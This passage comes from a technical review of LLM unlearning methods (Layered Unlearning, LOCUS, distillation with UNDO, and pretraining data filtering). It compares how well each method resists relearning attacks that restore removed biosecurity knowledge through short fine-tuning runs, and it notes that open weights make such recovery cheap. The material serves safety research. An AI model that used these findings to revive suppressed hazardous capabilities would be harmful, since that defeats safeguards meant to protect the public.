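| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Average | 42.5% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 46.5% |

The barrier works in one direction, as the theory predicts. Fold A stays well hidden from someone who has only C, but in most cases someone who has A recovers the rest at least as easily as before. With raw text, RMU's average benefit almost disappears. The layered version of SimNPO gave more even protection, cutting average accuracy from 50.8% to 41.8% with questions and from 50.5% to 41.7% with raw text.

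Layered Unlearning aims to block access to the knowledge in several ways, and does not try to remove the knowledge itself. It also takes more computation than ordinary unlearning, needs separate tuning at every stage, and becomes harder with more folds because the model must distinguish every pair of folds. The researchers accepted models that lost up to 10% of their accuracy on retained material.

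A company that handles deletion requests one at a time already follows a similar schedule, because Bob's data stays in the retain set while the company deletes Alice's. If the result carries over, training on Bob's data should revive Alice's less easily than training on Alice's data revives Bob's. But Layered Unlearning unlearns the first set again at every later stage, so the company would have to keep Alice's data to use this method.

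### Aiming at the parts that carry a capability

LOCUS, the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, is meant to change only the parts of a model that produce hazardous answers. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between them, one component at a time. A component counts as important if inserting the harmless activation makes the right answer to the hazardous question lose its lead, or if the reverse swap strengthens a hazardous answer. The search narrows from layers to single weight matrices, and then to about 1% of the weights in those matrices.

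In the selected matrices, LOCUS finds the main directions Q in which hazardous and harmless activations differ, after removing any part that general text also uses. It then weakens the response to them:

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

where λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength. Finally, 100 steps of unlearning training adjust the selected weights, with each gradient projected away from directions that affect retained data.

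To test recovery, the researchers attached a rank-8 adapter to each of three unlearned models and trained it on 100 biosecurity samples at a learning rate of 0.0001.

| Model (original accuracy) | Method | Start | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (64.8%) | Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| | LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
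| Gemma-3-4B (60.9%) | Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 60.8% |
| | LOCUS | 39.0% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| Phi-4-mini (58.6%) | Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 49.2% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| | LOCUS | 39.8% | 41.2% | 43.9% | 48.6% | 53.8% |

Between steps 25 and 100, LOCUS's lead over gradient ascent shrank from 16.5 points to 6.1 on Qwen, from 13.6 to 5.6 on Gemma, and from 11.5 to 4.6 on Phi. By step 100, the LOCUS models had regained about three quarters of their lost accuracy and were still recovering. In all three cases, the LOCUS models took 50 steps to reach roughly the accuracy that the gradient ascent models reached in 10.

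The delay is particularly informative because linear probes had suggested that LOCUS removed the knowledge. After gradient ascent, probes on Qwen's intermediate layers could still identify the right answer 67–68% of the time. After LOCUS, probes on the layers it had targeted were right only about 31.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. A short adapter run still restored most of the model's accuracy. There was no retrained control, so some of the gain could be new learning, but 100 samples are unlikely to teach a model enough about biosecurity to raise its accuracy by 20 points.

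LOCUS has a clearer advantage in preserving general ability. The Qwen model kept 95.8% of its original performance after LOCUS, compared with 87.4% after gradient ascent. LOCUS took 33 minutes on one GPU, which the paper describes as 34 times faster than "full retraining". But the paper's retraining time of 18.5 hours on one GPU is far too short for pretraining an eight-billion-weight model from scratch.

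### Starting again with new weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then train a randomly initialized network of the same design to reproduce the unlearned model's next-token probabilities. Because the new network doesn't inherit the old weights, hidden knowledge can reach it only through those outputs, which unlearning has already changed.

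The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter English-Korean model on two billion tokens and tried to remove its Korean. In a second experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division from models while keeping addition and subtraction. They then retrained each model for 500 steps at several learning rates and judged it by the rate at which the removed ability returned fastest.

Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods tested, and some distilled models relearned almost as slowly as a control that had never seen the material. This is better evidence of removal than there is for any of the methods that need less compute, because the comparison with the control accounts for new learning. The result depends on which unlearned model is distilled, though. On arithmetic, distillation helped RMU less. The RMU model still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems and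 only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible.

The obvious drawback is that the developer has to train a whole new network. UNDO, the cheaper version, replaces only part of the old weights:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is entirely new. At its strongest setting, UNDO needs 60–80% of the compute used for retraining, which would still be a very large amount for a leading model. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run. They could apply unlearning to the large model first and add little to the total compute. Distillation also works with unlabelled text, so less than 0.01% of the training data needs labels that identify what to forget.

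Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before a model can learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. A perfectly filtered model is equivalent to a retrained control, so it has no hidden knowledge for further training to revive. Someone who has the missing documents can still train it on them, as they could with any model.

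The filter need not take much computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. A classifier with 400 million weights that reads every token would therefore add less than 2% to the computation needed to train a model with eight billion. Accuracy is the harder problem. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering of a full training collection impractical, and the model will train on any hazardous document the filter misses. Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so it cannot satisfy deletion requests made after training.

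### Comparing the results

The table shows the fraction of the lost score that relearning restored, calculated as the rise during relearning divided by the drop caused by unlearning. These figures do not rank the methods fairly, because the models, starting points and attacks differ.

| Remedy and base method | Further training | Regained without remedy | Regained with remedy | Effect on other abilities |
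|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on NPO, Fan and colleagues | 60 WMDP samples | 97% | 76% | MMLU down 2 points |
| SAM on NPO, Wang and colleagues | 60 WMDP samples | 94% | 10% | – |
| ILU on RMU | 60 WMDP samples | 100% | 44% | MMLU unchanged |
| BECON on NPO | 60 WMDP samples | 97% | 26% | ARC down 5 points on another model |
| UMU on gradient difference | About 4 TOFU questions | 34% | 8% | Retained answers improved |
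| LOCUS, compared with gradient ascent | 100 adapter steps | 99% | 76% | 4% of general ability lost, against 13% |
| Layered RMU | One WMDP fold, raw text | 47.3% accuracy | 46.5% accuracy | Up to 10% loss allowed |
| Distillation | 500 steps | Fast relearning | Near the control at best | Depends on the unlearned model |

Such numbers mean little on their own, as the two SAM rows show. Both groups used Zephyr-7B, NPO and one pass over 60 samples from the same forget set. But before relearning, Fan and colleagues' model had fallen to 26% accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' only to 44%. The second model had forgotten less, so its accuracy was probably easier to hold steady. BECON's 26% looks better than the first SAM result and worse than the second, but the BECON paper does not test SAM on this task.

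Whether it is enough to make recovery take more training depends on who controls that training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can limit the number of steps and the learning rate, so a method that holds for 20 samples or 25 steps may be useful there. Such a method offers much less protection once the weights are public. LOCUS's own 100 training steps took about 12 minutes on one GPU. At that pace, five times as many steps would take about an hour.
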